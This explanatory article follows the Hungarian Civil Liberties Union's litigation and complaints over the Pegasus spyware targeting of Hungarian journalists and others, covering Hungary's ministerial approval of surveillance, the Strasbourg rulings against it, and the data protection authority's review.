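# The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) and the Pegasus spyware cases in Hungary

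## Who was targeted with Pegasus in Hungary, and what did the law allow?

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group makes and sells to states. It gives its operator access to a phone's data, microphone and camera. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that about 300 Hungarian phone numbers, including those of journalists and lawyers, were on a leaked list of possible targets. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union took on seven of the people affected as clients and has since brought their cases to ministers, the data protection authority, the courts and bodies abroad. The organisation was founded in 1994 and is known by its Hungarian initials, TASZ (Társaság a Szabadságjogokért), though its English pages use HCLU.

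Viktor Orbán's government, in power until 2026, eventually admitted that the state had used Pegasus but insisted that every use was legal. TASZ responds that Hungarian law permits almost any surveillance in the name of national security, so the fact that a use was legal proves very little.

### The spyware and the leaked list

A Pegasus operator can read the messages, emails and photos on an infected phone and turn on its microphone and camera remotely. Encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp give no protection, because the operator sees whatever appears on the screen, as Direkt36's *Hungarian journalists and critics of Orbán were targeted with Pegasus* explained. Direkt36, a Hungarian investigative news outlet, was the only Hungarian member of the group that worked on the leak.

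Pegasus enters a phone through software flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Older attacks needed the owner to tap a link. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) documented attacks from May 2018 onwards that need no action by the owner, including one in July 2021 on a fully updated iPhone 12. Pegasus can leave traces, contrary to NSO's advertising, because iPhones log which programs have used the network. Amnesty's analysts found a program called "bh" in those logs, which had run seconds after a phone was diverted to a Pegasus server. The same name appears in the code of a Pegasus sample from 2016.

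The list held more than 50,000 phone numbers from some 50 countries. Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists in Paris, obtained it together with Amnesty and shared it with 17 media outlets. They concluded that NSO's state customers had picked the numbers as targets from 2016 onwards. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone or that an attack succeeded. Only a forensic examination can establish that. Direkt36 reported that of the 67 phones Amnesty examined worldwide, 23 had been infected, 14 carried traces of an attempt, and 30 yielded nothing conclusive. Many owners in the last group had since replaced their phones, and Android phones store too little of the relevant data, so a lack of traces does not rule out an attack.

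NSO disputed the list and suggested that the numbers came from a register that mobile networks use to locate phones. Direkt36 replied that looking up a number in that register can be a first step in an attack, since it shows the operator whether the phone is on and which country it is in. More than half of the phones that were forensically examined carried traces of Pegasus, which would be hard to explain if the list were unrelated to the spyware.

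The leaked data did not name the customer behind the Hungarian numbers, so in July 2021 the case against the Hungarian state was circumstantial, though fairly strong. NSO sells only to states, and both a former Hungarian security officer and a former NSO employee said that Hungary had Pegasus. Some of the numbers belonged to convicted criminals whom Hungarian authorities had investigated. Others belonged to all the guests at a June 2018 dinner at the home of Zoltán Varga, a media owner, where they discussed founding a think tank. Amnesty found that one guest's phone had been infected four days before the dinner. Two weeks after the dinner, a former employee with close government ties warned Varga that such gatherings were dangerous.

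### The government's answers

Before publication, the government told Direkt36 that it was "not aware of any alleged data collection". Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó then denied the reports. He may have believed his denial. According to the sources in Direkt36's *How Pegasus was brought to Hungary*, very few people in government knew that the state had the spyware.

Other ministers were more guarded. Interior Minister Sándor Pintér said that the services had carried out no illegal surveillance since 29 May 2010, which did not rule out legal surveillance (Telex, *What is Hungary's procedure for secret surveillance?*). Justice Minister Judit Varga would not say whether Hungary had bought Pegasus, but remarked that "every country needs such tools" (Spike, 2021, *Hungarians protest over alleged government spying*). On 26 July 2021, members of the ruling party, Fidesz, stayed away from a session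 of parliament's national security committee, so nobody could question Pintér. They attended on 20 September, but everything said there is secret until the end of 2050. The committee's opposition chairman could report only that neither Pintér nor the justice ministry's state secretary, Pál Völner, had clearly denied the use of Pegasus against journalists and politicians.

In November 2021, senior Fidesz MP Lajos Kósa told reporters, apparently by accident, that the Interior Ministry had bought Pegasus. Prosecutors soon called his statement "not in line with the facts", according to DW's *Hungarian journalists sue state over Pegasus spyware* (2022). The government later acknowledged using the spyware, and from then on Pintér and Orbán maintained that all of its use had been legal, according to Direkt36's *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*.

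Kósa and the prosecutors may each have been partly right. According to Direkt36, whose account relies on anonymous sources, the buyer was the Special Service for National Security, an agency under the Interior Ministry that carries out technical surveillance for the other services. On 11 October 2017 the parliamentary committee, including its opposition members, voted to let the agency buy a phone-hacking tool without a public tender. The description given to the committee did not name the product. Direkt36 reported that the agency paid about six million euros and bought the tool through a Hungarian broker, Communication Technologies Ltd. The broker later sued over the report and lost, after its lawyer declined to tell the court whether the company had taken part in the purchase.

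The Special Service ran Pegasus for other agencies, including the Constitution Protection Office, Hungary's domestic counterintelligence service, and the Information Office, its civilian foreign intelligence service. A TASZ client who finds traces of Pegasus on a phone therefore still does not know which agency wanted the data.

### The seven clients

TASZ gives free legal help to several thousand people a year and represents clients in dozens of court cases. On 28 January 2022 (ANSA, *Pegasus*, 2022), it announced proceedings for six people, and a seventh joined soon after. Analysts have confirmed infections on the phones of three of them.

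Szabolcs Panyi reports on national security and foreign policy for Direkt36 and co-wrote its first articles on Pegasus. Amnesty found that his phone had been hacked repeatedly in 2019, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed the finding. The first infection, in April, came shortly after he had sent two ministries questions about a Russian-led bank that was moving to Budapest. At least ten times that year, his phone was infected within a few business days after he asked government officials for comment. A reporter who sends many such requests would see some overlap by chance, but ten cases make it more likely that the spyware's operator was Hungarian.

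Brigitta Csikász covers crime and corruption. Direkt36's *Hungarian journalist reporting on corruption surveilled with Pegasus for months* described traces of the spyware on her phone from early April to mid-November 2019, when she was writing a series of about a dozen articles on the misuse of EU funds. Surveillance of her phone and Panyi's began one day apart, and one attack on hers came from an iMessage account also used against his, which suggests a single operator. The government did not answer questions about her, though Szijjártó had recently said that journalists, too, could be watched if they threatened the nation's security and interests.

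The photojournalist Dániel Németh follows the yachts and private jets of Hungary's ruling elite, and in 2020 photographed Szijjártó on the yacht of a businessman with large public contracts. His number is not on the leaked list, which predates the attack on him. Direkt36's *He has been uncovering the lavish lifestyle of Viktor Orbán's circles* (2021) reported that Citizen Lab found Pegasus on both his phones and Amnesty confirmed it. One phone was infected from 1 to 9 July 2021 and the other from 5 to 9 July. The second was an old phone with a prepaid card. Németh had reactivated it on 4 July, the day before it was infected, because he feared surveillance.

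The evidence is weaker for Adrien Beauduin, a Belgian-Canadian student at the Central European University in Budapest who joined the protests against its expulsion from Hungary. Police detained him at another demonstration in December 2018 on suspicion of attacking officers, and the authorities eventually dropped the charges. Amnesty found signs of an attempt to infect his phone with Pegasus but could not establish that it had succeeded.

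For two clients, the list is the only evidence of targeting. Dávid Dercsényi, then a journalist at the news site hvg.hu, had written about a Syrian man whom Hungary tried for terrorism, a case of great political value to the government. The list included three numbers in his name, one of them used by his former wife. He had thrown the phones away before anyone could test them. Ilona Patócs is the defence lawyer of István Hatvani, who was serving a sentence for the 1996 murder of a businessman. In June 2019 a Slovak contract killer told a court that he had committed the murder, and Patócs's number appeared on the list shortly afterwards. According to Direkt36's *The attorney became a Pegasus target*, she used an Android phone that the available methods could not test.

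TASZ describes the last client only as a private individual who wishes to remain anonymous, and gives neither an occupation nor a forensic result.

### How a minister approves surveillance

Hungarian law allows secret surveillance by two routes. In a criminal investigation, the surveillance must relate to a specific offence, and the police need permission from a judge, who must give detailed reasons. The police must destroy irrelevant material within eight days. If the case leads to charges, the material goes into the file, where the defence can read it. This is how Patócs learned that investigators had recorded her contacts with the Slovak killer in 2018, when they were tapping his phone. Nobody has notified her of any surveillance in 2019.

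The National Security Act of 1995 governs national security surveillance in Hungary. Its main provisions appear in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016).

1. The head of a service applies to the justice minister. The heads of the Constitution Protection Office, the Information Office and the Military National Security Service may do so, as may the head of the Special Service for one of its own tasks. The Counter Terrorism Centre, which is part of the police, uses the same procedure for its national security work.
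2. The application identifies the place and the person, or a "range of persons". It also describes the measure, gives its start and end dates and argues that it is necessary. The service may use secret methods only if it cannot obtain the intelligence in any other way.
3. The minister has 72 hours to grant the request or, if it is ill-founded, to reject it. There is no appeal. In urgent cases the head of the service may start the surveillance at once, pending the minister's decision.
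4. A permission lasts for up to 90 days, and the minister may extend it by another 90 if the service asks. The minister has no right to know what the surveillance has produced so far.
5. The minister does not inform the person concerned. The Act provides for no notice afterwards either.

The Act covers searches of homes, the opening of post, the interception of communications and the collection of data from computers, but has no separate rules for spyware. TASZ learned from its Pegasus litigation that the minister decides without knowing which technology the service will use. *Jogi kontroll, alapjogvédelem, valódi nemzetbiztonság* (Remport and Vissy, 2026), a TASZ paper on reforming surveillance law, argues that this rules out any real test of proportionality. The objection is a good one, because listening to someone's calls for three months is a much smaller intrusion than copying everything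 on their phone and using it as a bug.

Direkt36, citing the weekly *168 Óra*, reported that ministers issued 1,038 such permissions in 2015 and around 1,200 to 1,300 a year by the end of the decade. They issued nearly 500 in the first three and a half months of 2021. Judit Varga told Telex that she had left the signing to Völner, although Direkt36 interprets the law as allowing a deputy to sign only when the minister is unable to. As of May 2026, the justice minister still gave the approvals and, according to Remport and Vissy, had granted every request.

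### Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary

The European Court of Human Rights had examined this system before Pegasus reached Hungary. Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who then worked for a Budapest watchdog organisation and later for TASZ, complained to the Court in 2014 about the surveillance powers of the Counter Terrorism Centre. They did not have to show that anyone had watched them, because in the Court's view a law that exposes everyone to possible secret surveillance already interferes with private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. On 12 January 2016 the Court found unanimously that Hungary had violated that article.

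Hungary's Constitutional Court had upheld the system in 2013. It reasoned that threats to national security need not be crimes, and that averting them takes political decisions, which belong to the executive. But it required the minister to give reasons, so that parliament's national security committee and the ombudsman could check the decisions.

The Strasbourg judges accepted part of this. They thought "terrorist acts" a clear enough ground for surveillance, and accepted that a minister might be better placed than a judge from an operational standpoint. They did not require a judge to approve all surveillance in advance, since extensive review by courts afterwards can make up for the lack of prior approval, but Hungary had neither. The Court applied a test of "strict necessity", under which surveillance must be needed both to safeguard democratic institutions in general and to obtain vital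 intelligence in the particular operation. It found a minister's supervision too political to ensure that assessment. The law also did not oblige the service to supply facts that would support a suspicion against the individual, and its phrase "range of persons" could include anyone.

The European Court of Human Rights also doubted the checks on which the Constitutional Court had relied. It was not persuaded that the parliamentary committee could give redress to individuals, and the ombudsman had never looked into secret surveillance. People who never learn that the state watched them cannot complain about it. The European Court also recalled its earlier ruling that surveillance of the media requires a judge or a similar body to approve it in advance, because a later review cannot restore the confidentiality of a journalist's source. Four of TASZ's seven clients are journalists, and Hungarian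 law makes no exception for journalists or lawyers.

The applicants received 4,000 euros for their costs but no damages. They lost a separate complaint under Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, because that article does not oblige a state to offer a remedy against its own legislation. The judgment concerned only the Counter Terrorism Centre, but the rules the Court found inadequate are in the National Security Act, which also applies to the other services.

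TASZ's main argument starts from a point it made in *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair*, that surveillance can breach fundamental rights and still comply with the letter of Hungarian law. Hungarian law requires only an application in proper form and the minister's approval. The Convention also requires that the operation be strictly necessary and that someone independent be able to check this. When ministers said that everything had been legal, and the data protection authority agreed in January 2022, they were referring to the Hungarian requirements.

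This criticism of the system is hard to fault, since the Court said much the same in 2016. But it does not establish what happened to any one client, because the Court reviewed the rules and not an actual operation. A service could in principle have had a sound reason for watching one of the seven. Only the application and the minister's reasons would show whether it did, and the state keeps both secret.

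## Where did TASZ complain outside the Hungarian courts, and what came of it?

On 28 January 2022, TASZ announced that it would take its clients' cases to every authority that might help. The announcement, *Pegasus case*, listed the ministers in charge of the secret services, parliament's National Security Committee, the ombudsman, the courts and the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH). Abroad, TASZ turned to the European Commission, Israel's attorney general and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

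TASZ expected little from the Hungarian bodies but had good reasons to try them. The Strasbourg court normally hears only people who have first used the remedies available at home. TASZ also thought it would gain something either way. Its clients might find out, at least in part, who had watched them and why. If they did not, TASZ believed the refusals would show that only the goodwill of the services and politicians limits surveillance. Because TASZ would count any refusal as support for its argument, the reasons each body gave matter more than the number of refusals.

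By July 2022, TASZ had filed 11 complaints with the ministers and the parliamentary committee and a joint complaint with the ombudsman. It had also filed 12 lawsuits, with almost as many to follow, and brought seven cases before NAIH.

### The ministers and parliament

Under the National Security Act, anyone who suspects a secret service of acting unlawfully can complain to the minister in charge of it, who investigates and reports back. When TASZ filed its complaints, the Constitution Protection Office answered to the interior minister and the Information Office to the foreign minister. TASZ objected that a government minister would be investigating surveillance that may have served the government's interests, and said such inquiries never produce anything of substance.

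An earlier complaint came from Tivadar Hüttl, a lawyer who often works for TASZ and now represents its Pegasus clients. In September 2015 he was on the phone to a member of the European Parliament when the line went dead, and the politician then heard fragments of their conversation played back. Hüttl complained to three ministries. According to the Strasbourg judgment in *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022), all three replied that he had not been under *unlawful* surveillance. This left open whether nobody had watched him or a service had done so with the justice minister's permission.

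A complainant who rejects the minister's answer can go to the National Security Committee, which declined to investigate Hüttl's case. Media Defence, which supports the four journalists' cases, reported in *The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and its coordinated fight* that the "National Security Council" (probably this committee) had found no breach of the journalists' rights. Media Defence did not mention any reasons for the finding.

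By then, the committee had shown that it could do little about Pegasus. At its secret session in September 2021, two months after the Fidesz boycott, opposition members proposed a fact-finding inquiry, which would have given the committee access to the services' documents. TASZ's *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022) cites a statement by the committee's chairman that the governing party's members refused. Justice Minister Judit Varga was invited but did not attend. Without the documents, the committee could not check what a minister told it about any individual.

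### The ombudsman and the prosecutors

Hungary's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, has wider powers. He can see some classified data, recommend a remedy to the responsible ministry, initiate criminal proceedings and bring a violation before parliament. He cannot see documents that would reveal a service's sources or technical methods, and must ask the minister to examine those for him.

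The commissioner, Ákos Kozma, told TASZ that the matter was NAIH's responsibility. He had explained his position on 11 August 2021 in a written answer to an opposition MP. He argued that spyware mainly affects the right to the protection of personal data, for which the constitution provides a specialised authority, and that a specific power takes precedence over a general one. The law on his office also requires him to refer data protection problems to NAIH, which had just opened an inquiry.

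TASZ called the commissioner's refusal "completely unfounded" and pointed to a Constitutional Court decision that obliges the ombudsman to investigate abuses by the secret services. TASZ's argument is stronger. Kozma himself conceded that the law does not stop him from acting to protect personal data, and in its 2013 ruling the Constitutional Court relied on the ombudsman as a check on the minister. The hacking also raises more than data protection issues, because hacking a reporter's phone affects press freedom and hacking a lawyer's phone affects the confidentiality of the defence.

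Prosecutors in Budapest carried out a separate investigation after a criminal complaint and closed it in June 2022, concluding that nobody had gathered secret intelligence without authorisation. According to the news site Hungarian Politics, they examined classified documents but did not look into what type of software the authorities had used. They asked only whether the legal conditions for secret surveillance had been met, and noted that a target need not be suspected of any crime.

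TASZ found the outcome understandable because the law was so permissive, and knew of no case in which anyone had committed the offence of illegal surveillance. The prosecutors' finding is some evidence that no agency used Pegasus without the minister's knowledge. The prosecutors did not ask whether the minister had good reason to sign, or whether spyware was a proportionate way to get the information.

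### The European Commission and Israel

TASZ filed a complaint with the European Commission for Adrien Beauduin, whose Belgian citizenship gave it a reason to involve the European Union. EU data protection rules do not cover surveillance by national security services, so TASZ based the complaint on free movement, the right of EU citizens to live and work in other member states.

TASZ argued that secret services are more likely to take an interest in foreigners than in Hungarians, and that this may amount to discrimination. It added that weak safeguards could deter people from moving to Hungary, especially journalists, lawyers and others who must keep confidences. Beauduin was a student, but according to TASZ the EU's Court of Justice treats university education as a form of employment. TASZ admitted that nobody could prove discrimination in secret surveillance, but argued that this should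 not deprive EU citizens of their rights.

On 17 August 2022, TASZ reported that the Commission had rejected the complaint. The reply only listed the EU laws available to people whose data protection rights have been infringed. TASZ objected that none of these laws applies to national security services, and that it had complained about a systemic lack of control rather than a particular misuse of Beauduin's data. The objection is fair, since the reply didn't address the lack of control. But the free-movement argument was unlikely to succeed. It depended on a deterrent effect for which TASZ had no direct evidence, and Beauduin himself had come to Hungary to study.

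TASZ also worked with the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. In 2023 the Parliament called for stronger safeguards for victims, a fund for their legal costs and free technical help. According to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026), none of these measures had been introduced by November 2026.

The Israeli complaint concerned the sale of the spyware. TASZ filed it for Beauduin, Szabolcs Panyi and a third client, with help from Eitay Mack, an Israeli lawyer who campaigns against arms exports to autocracies. They asked the attorney general to investigate whether NSO had committed a crime when it obtained an export licence for Hungary, knowing that a government there could misuse Pegasus more easily than elsewhere. The dates give the argument some support, since the Strasbourg court had condemned Hungary's surveillance rules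 well over a year before the parliamentary committee cleared the way for the purchase.

NSO did not immediately comment on the complaint. SecurityWeek's *Israeli Lawyer, Hungarian Rights Group Target Pegasus Spyware* quoted NSO's earlier position that Israel's defence ministry regulates its sales and that its customers are legitimate law enforcement agencies acting "under warrants". In Hungarian national security cases, a minister can sign the warrant. TASZ has reported the Commission's refusal but no decision from Israel, and Media Defence's later account does not mention an Israeli decision either.

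### Applicants who cannot prove surveillance

In its largest case at the European Court of Human Rights, TASZ works with the human rights lawyer Balázs Tóth to represent 36 journalists, activists and NGO workers who do not claim to have been hacked. None of them is among TASZ's seven Pegasus clients. TASZ intended to take those clients' cases to the court only if they failed in Hungary.

Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights usually have to show that the state has done something to them personally. Victims of secret surveillance can rarely do this, so since *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) the Court has, under certain conditions, accepted applicants who cannot prove they were watched. According to TASZ, these applicants can instead show that surveillance is likely because their country lacks adequate safeguards and their own position puts them at high risk.

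The 2016 judgment in *Szabó and Vissy* had already dealt with Hungary's safeguards. As evidence of risk, TASZ cites statements from 2016 and 2017 in which three senior politicians, including Orbán, argued that the secret services should deal with NGOs in the "Soros network", a label for groups associated with the financier George Soros. In 2020, the foreign ministry told embassies in the EU to report on Hungarian journalists who came for training. These incidents show official hostility but not surveillance. When TASZ set out the argument, the known victims of Pegasus attacks included journalists but no NGO workers.

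The applicants may not need to prove a special risk. Szabó and Vissy had also argued that their work for an NGO put them at particular risk. The Court observed that working for an NGO was not among the legal grounds for surveillance, according to a summary by Law Pluralism, a university website. It still accepted their complaint because the law exposed everyone to surveillance.

The Court registered the 36 complaints in February 2023, and there has been no public sign of a ruling since. Its *Press country profile* (2026) for Hungary, updated in July 2026, does not mention them, but it covers only cases the Court considers noteworthy. The only pending case it lists, *Knopp v. Hungary*, is also about secret surveillance. An 88-year-old businessman under investigation in the United States fears that the Hungarian authorities recorded his calls and monitored his emails at the Americans' request.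 On 9 June 2026 a chamber of seven judges passed the case to the Grand Chamber of 17. The Grand Chamber's judgment may well decide what TASZ's applicants have to show.

### Hüttl v. Hungary

Hüttl won his own case on 29 September 2022, exactly six years after he applied. Three judges found unanimously that Hungary had violated his right to private life, and their judgment was final immediately. It did not establish that anyone had tapped his phone. He received 1,500 euros for his costs but none of the 3,000 euros he claimed in damages.

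The government had argued that Hüttl should also have filed a criminal complaint or gone to NAIH. The Court disagreed, because an applicant who has tried one remedy need not try another with essentially the same purpose, and Hüttl had already complained to the ministers. This could help the Pegasus clients, who have also complained to ministers.

The government also presented NAIH as a safeguard that the Court had not considered in 2016. But NAIH cannot by law access some categories of secret service data, and must ask the responsible minister to examine them and rely on the answer. NAIH itself had raised serious concerns about this arrangement in its annual report for 2019. The Court concluded that an inquiry by NAIH could not make up for the defects it had found in 2016.

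Two years later, in *Klaudia Csikós v. Hungary* (2024), the Court ruled for another Hungarian who suspected surveillance. It found that Csikós, a journalist, had lacked adequate means to challenge alleged surveillance aimed at revealing her sources. The judgment became final in February 2025. Voorhoof (2025), in *European Court of Human Rights*, places it in a line of cases that protect journalists' sources. The four journalists among TASZ's clients could rely on the judgment.

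### The unexecuted judgment

Winning in Strasbourg has not changed Hungarian law. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member states' governments, supervises whether countries carry out the Court's judgments, and NGOs may send it submissions. TASZ sent one on *Szabó and Vissy*, written by the two applicants themselves, on 26 January 2022, two days before it announced its Pegasus plan.

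They recalled that in August 2017 the Interior Ministry had published a bill that would have defined the conditions for surveillance more clearly and involved NAIH in the approvals. The bill would also have let NAIH investigate during and after an operation. TASZ thought it fell short of the judgment but would have added essential safeguards. The bill never reached parliament.

In its action plan of January 2021, the government blamed the delay on the judgment's complexity and ambiguity. It was also comparing other countries' laws and waiting for the Court to rule on further issues in pending cases. TASZ replied that a government may choose among several acceptable systems but may not keep one that the Court has condemned. It also pointed out that the government had not mentioned NAIH when defending the original case in 2014, although NAIH had existed since 2012. Eight months later, the Court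 decided the question of NAIH against the government in *Hüttl*.

TASZ asked that an independent body, preferably a court, approve surveillance, that the conditions for it be precise, and that the services notify people afterwards. In March 2023 the Committee of Ministers adopted *Interim Resolution CM/ResDH(2023)33*, which covers both *Szabó and Vissy* and *Hüttl*. The Committee noted "with deepest concern" that Hungary had provided no written information, although officials had said in October 2022 that they were preparing legislation. It called for a draft law and a timetable, and set a deadline of 30 September 2023 for a new action plan.

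The Committee of Ministers can press a government but cannot rewrite its laws. Remport and Vissy noted in May 2026 that a decade had not been enough for a reform. In July, under the new government, Hüttl (2026) wrote with Szabó in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik* that a serious debate on the subject had still not begun, but might at last do so.

### Brejza v. Poland

TASZ has also tried to influence the Court's case law through the case of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish opposition politician targeted with Pegasus. The spyware gave the Polish authorities access to ten years of his communications, and material from his phone was later altered and used against him in an election campaign. TASZ intervened in the case on 26 February 2025 with Data Rights France, the Greek organisation Homo Digitalis and the Catalan organisation Irídia.

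The four organisations asked the Court to relax the rule that applicants must first try every remedy in their own country. The Court already excuses people from proving secret surveillance, and the organisations argued that it should also excuse them from trying remedies that the law or experience shows to be useless. They cited TASZ's seven clients, who had obtained no redress from any Hungarian institution. If the Court agreed, future applicants could skip the years of domestic complaints that TASZ has pursued.

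The organisations also proposed a different kind of compensation. Most victims mainly want to know what the state collected and who received it, so the organisations argued that a court should be able to declassify unlawfully obtained material and show it to them, after a delay if an operation is still under way. They also wanted stricter rules for spyware, requiring that whoever approves its use know exactly what the tool can do, that the service log every access to the phone, and that the intrusion narrow as the operation proceeds.

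TASZ wants judges to take over from the minister in approving surveillance, but the organisations pointed out that some national security surveillance in Hungary already needs a judge's approval, and that judges granted every such request between 2010 and 2021. They concluded that judicial approval becomes a formality unless judges have technical expertise and full information and are rotated regularly. The case still appears to be pending.

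## What did the data protection authority find, and does TASZ's criticism hold?

On 31 January 2022, three days after TASZ announced its proceedings, NAIH's president, Attila Péterfalvi, reported that the authority had found no unlawful use of Pegasus in Hungary. NAIH's staff had read secret applications for surveillance and the minister's decisions on them, so the finding carries more weight than the government's own assurances. TASZ objects that NAIH judged the files by an inadequate standard.

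### The investigation

NAIH opened the case on 9 August 2021, three weeks after the first articles. It had received no complaint and acted on its own initiative, as it has been able to do with the secret services since July 2018. Péterfalvi (2022) explained in *The Protection of Privacy During the Covert Collection of Information* that NAIH's staff may enter a service's premises, copy documents and question any employee.

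Péterfalvi gave more detail to the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware, which visited Budapest on 20 and 21 February 2023. According to the Parliament's *Mission report following the mission to Hungary* (2023), NAIH checked everyone the press had named. It also obtained statistics from the services on their use of Pegasus and picked a sample of cases to study closely. Péterfalvi could not remember whether the sample had 93 or 95 cases. He gave the committee no total for Pegasus operations, so it is unclear what share of them the sample covered.

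For each case NAIH asked 13 questions. Seven dealt with form and procedure, such as whether the head of the service had submitted the application, whether the minister had decided in time and whether the permission ran for more than 90 days. The other six went further:

- Did the application show that the surveillance was necessary in the interest of national security?
- Did it show that the service could not achieve its purpose without secret surveillance?
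- Did it show that all the requested methods were necessary?
- Did it show that the requested duration was necessary?
- Did the minister's decision follow reasonably from the application?
- Did the minister give detailed enough reasons, based on the facts of the case?

NAIH also read the contract for the spyware. Péterfalvi (2022) added in the Hungarian version of the article, *A magánszféra védelme a nemzetbiztonsági célú titkos információgyűjtés során*, that NAIH staff checked on site whether the services had properly documented the classification of their files.

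### What NAIH made public

Péterfalvi told a press conference that the roughly 100 permits had been "legitimate and justified", according to Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal*. He said that the services had used Pegasus only against crime and terrorism "and for activities stipulated by relevant Hungarian laws". That last phrase removes most of the restriction to crime and terrorism. He was more direct in Budapest, where he told the committee that the law allowed the use of Pegasus against any threat to national security.

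On 16 February, NAIH published a 55-page report in Hungarian and an English version, *Findings of the investigation of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Many details of the investigation are classified until 2050, according to The Budapest Times. Péterfalvi told the news site HVG that the use of Pegasus had been justified in every case, but Hungary Today noted that the public would never see the full grounds for that conclusion.

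Péterfalvi confirmed that the services had used Pegasus in several of the cases reported in the press. According to Direkt36, he said the services had cited national security risks as their reason. He later told the European Parliament's committee that some of the people named had not been under surveillance. He would not say who was in which group, so a journalist like Szabolcs Panyi cannot learn from the report whether a Hungarian service hacked his phone. Péterfalvi also declined to call the targets "victims", because in his view people are victims only if their data was processed unlawfully.

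According to the European Parliament's record, he said in Budapest that a judge, not the justice minister, had authorised the surveillance of the people named in the press. That is hard to reconcile with his article, which describes NAIH's review as covering nearly 100 applications and the minister's decisions on them. The record is rough and misspells several names, so the statement may be an interpreter's mistake. If the record is accurate, TASZ's clients have been directing much of their criticism at the wrong decision-maker.

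### The criminal complaint over the leaked list

NAIH also investigated how the phone numbers had become public. It found no sign of a data breach at the services, but its information security expert thought someone had probably gained unauthorised access to personal data. Péterfalvi reasoned that if an outsider had done so, the offences could range from misuse of personal data to espionage. NAIH therefore asked the investigating authorities to open criminal proceedings, though Péterfalvi doubted they could establish what had happened.

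NAIH never had the list. It asked Amnesty's Hungarian branch and international secretariat for help, and Péterfalvi complained that neither had cooperated. Áron Demeter of Amnesty Hungary told the European Parliament's committee that NAIH had demanded the names of more than 300 Hungarians and warned that Amnesty would be held accountable if it did not supply them. Amnesty Hungary replied that it had never had the list and suggested that NAIH ask the government. Demeter suspected that Amnesty was among the targets of the criminal complaint because the public report mentioned Amnesty 55 times, but the authorities had not contacted the organisation by February 2023.

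Demeter thought NAIH contradicted itself by blaming Amnesty for an incomplete investigation while concluding that everything had been lawful. He was partly right. NAIH could judge the files it had read without the list, but it had learned where the services used Pegasus from the services themselves. The list would have given it an independent way to check whether their answers were complete.

The expert's analysis, which Péterfalvi attached to his article, also supports some of the evidence TASZ's clients rely on. The expert noted that Citizen Lab had found Amnesty's forensic method sound, and that French and Belgian government inquiries had confirmed its results for people in those countries. He gave no reason to doubt the infections the two groups had found in Hungary.

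He was concerned that, judging by leaked and public documents, NSO's support engineers may have remote access to their customers' systems, and so perhaps to the data collected. NAIH was satisfied with the contract's promise to keep unauthorised outsiders away from the data, but that promise doesn't show what NSO could see in practice.

### Péterfalvi's defence

Péterfalvi rejected the suggestion that NAIH had merely checked paperwork. He told the committee that his staff had seen complete files, some of them on surveillance still in progress, and had examined what the threat was and whether it existed. He added that few countries allow their data protection authority to do this. NAIH had asked its counterparts across the EU, and many had no power over the secret services' data, while most of those that did had never used it.

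Péterfalvi fairly cites the limits of NAIH's mandate in his defence, since the authority applies Hungarian statutes and cannot set them aside. He conceded that the rules on the minister's approval had not changed since the Strasbourg court ruled against Hungary over them in 2016. He declined to predict whether the court would consider NAIH's newer power to open its own investigations a sufficient remedy. Later that year, in *Hüttl*, the court did not consider it sufficient.

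NAIH had also recommended better rules to parliament in 2016. It warned that the services submitted too many applications for one person to review in sufficient depth. It proposed that a committee of experts screen them if the minister kept the power to approve surveillance, and that NAIH independently review the minister's decisions. A government bill of 2017, later abandoned, would have partly adopted these proposals. The minister would have had to send each approval to NAIH within 48 hours, and NAIH would have had 72 hours to rule on it. The services could have intercepted the communications of journalists, members of parliament and clergy only with NAIH's consent.

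The English article and the Hungarian text give opposite accounts of Péterfalvi's view on transferring the minister's power to the courts. The English calls the transfer "an unacceptable solution", while the Hungarian calls it *kifogástalan*, which means "faultless". The Hungarian must be correct, since the same sentence cites independence and the separation of powers, which are arguments for using judges.

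This record makes it unfair to portray him simply as a defender of the system, but it also weakens his finding. If the minister could not study the applications properly, a permission with well-written reasons is poor evidence that anyone had weighed the case. NAIH had pointed out in its 2016 recommendations that the minister decides from documents that the applicant has "selected, edited and formulated".

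### Did NAIH check only the letter of the law?

Tivadar Hüttl of TASZ told the European Parliament's committee that NAIH had examined only whether the surveillance followed the letter of the law, and had not questioned the law itself. He is right that NAIH did not question the law, and Péterfalvi does not dispute this. But his claim that NAIH examined only compliance with the letter of the law is too strong, because six of the 13 questions concern necessity and the quality of the minister's reasoning. The Hungarian parliament's national security committee made a much more formal check. Its chairman, Zoltán Sas, told the visiting delegation that the committee could establish whether the permissions and deadlines were in order, but not whether anyone's privacy had been violated.

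Still, NAIH's questions about necessity are less demanding than they sound, because the law defines the interest of national security very broadly. It includes uncovering hidden efforts to harm the country's political or economic interests, and obtaining foreign information that the government needs for its decisions, even when there is no threat. A reporter with sources in foreign governments or companies could fall under the second part of that definition without having done anything wrong.

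Proportionality is a bigger gap. Péterfalvi wrote that NAIH must examine whether surveillance restricts privacy only as far as is necessary and proportionate, but none of the 13 questions covers this directly. The closest is whether the application showed that all the requested methods were necessary. But because applications do not describe the technology, the service could justify secret access to someone's phone without explaining why it needed Pegasus rather than something less intrusive. NAIH might have found the explanation elsewhere in the files, but the minister could not have weighed it.

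NAIH must also leave the examination of some of the most relevant documents to the responsible minister, as the Strasbourg court noted in *Hüttl*. TASZ's January 2022 submission to the Council of Europe lists these exceptions, which include any document with technical data on how the services' surveillance tools work. A service can withhold a whole document if it contains a single protected detail, and NAIH must give the minister at least 30 days to report on it. If NAIH and a service disagree about whether an exception applies, the minister in charge of the service decides.

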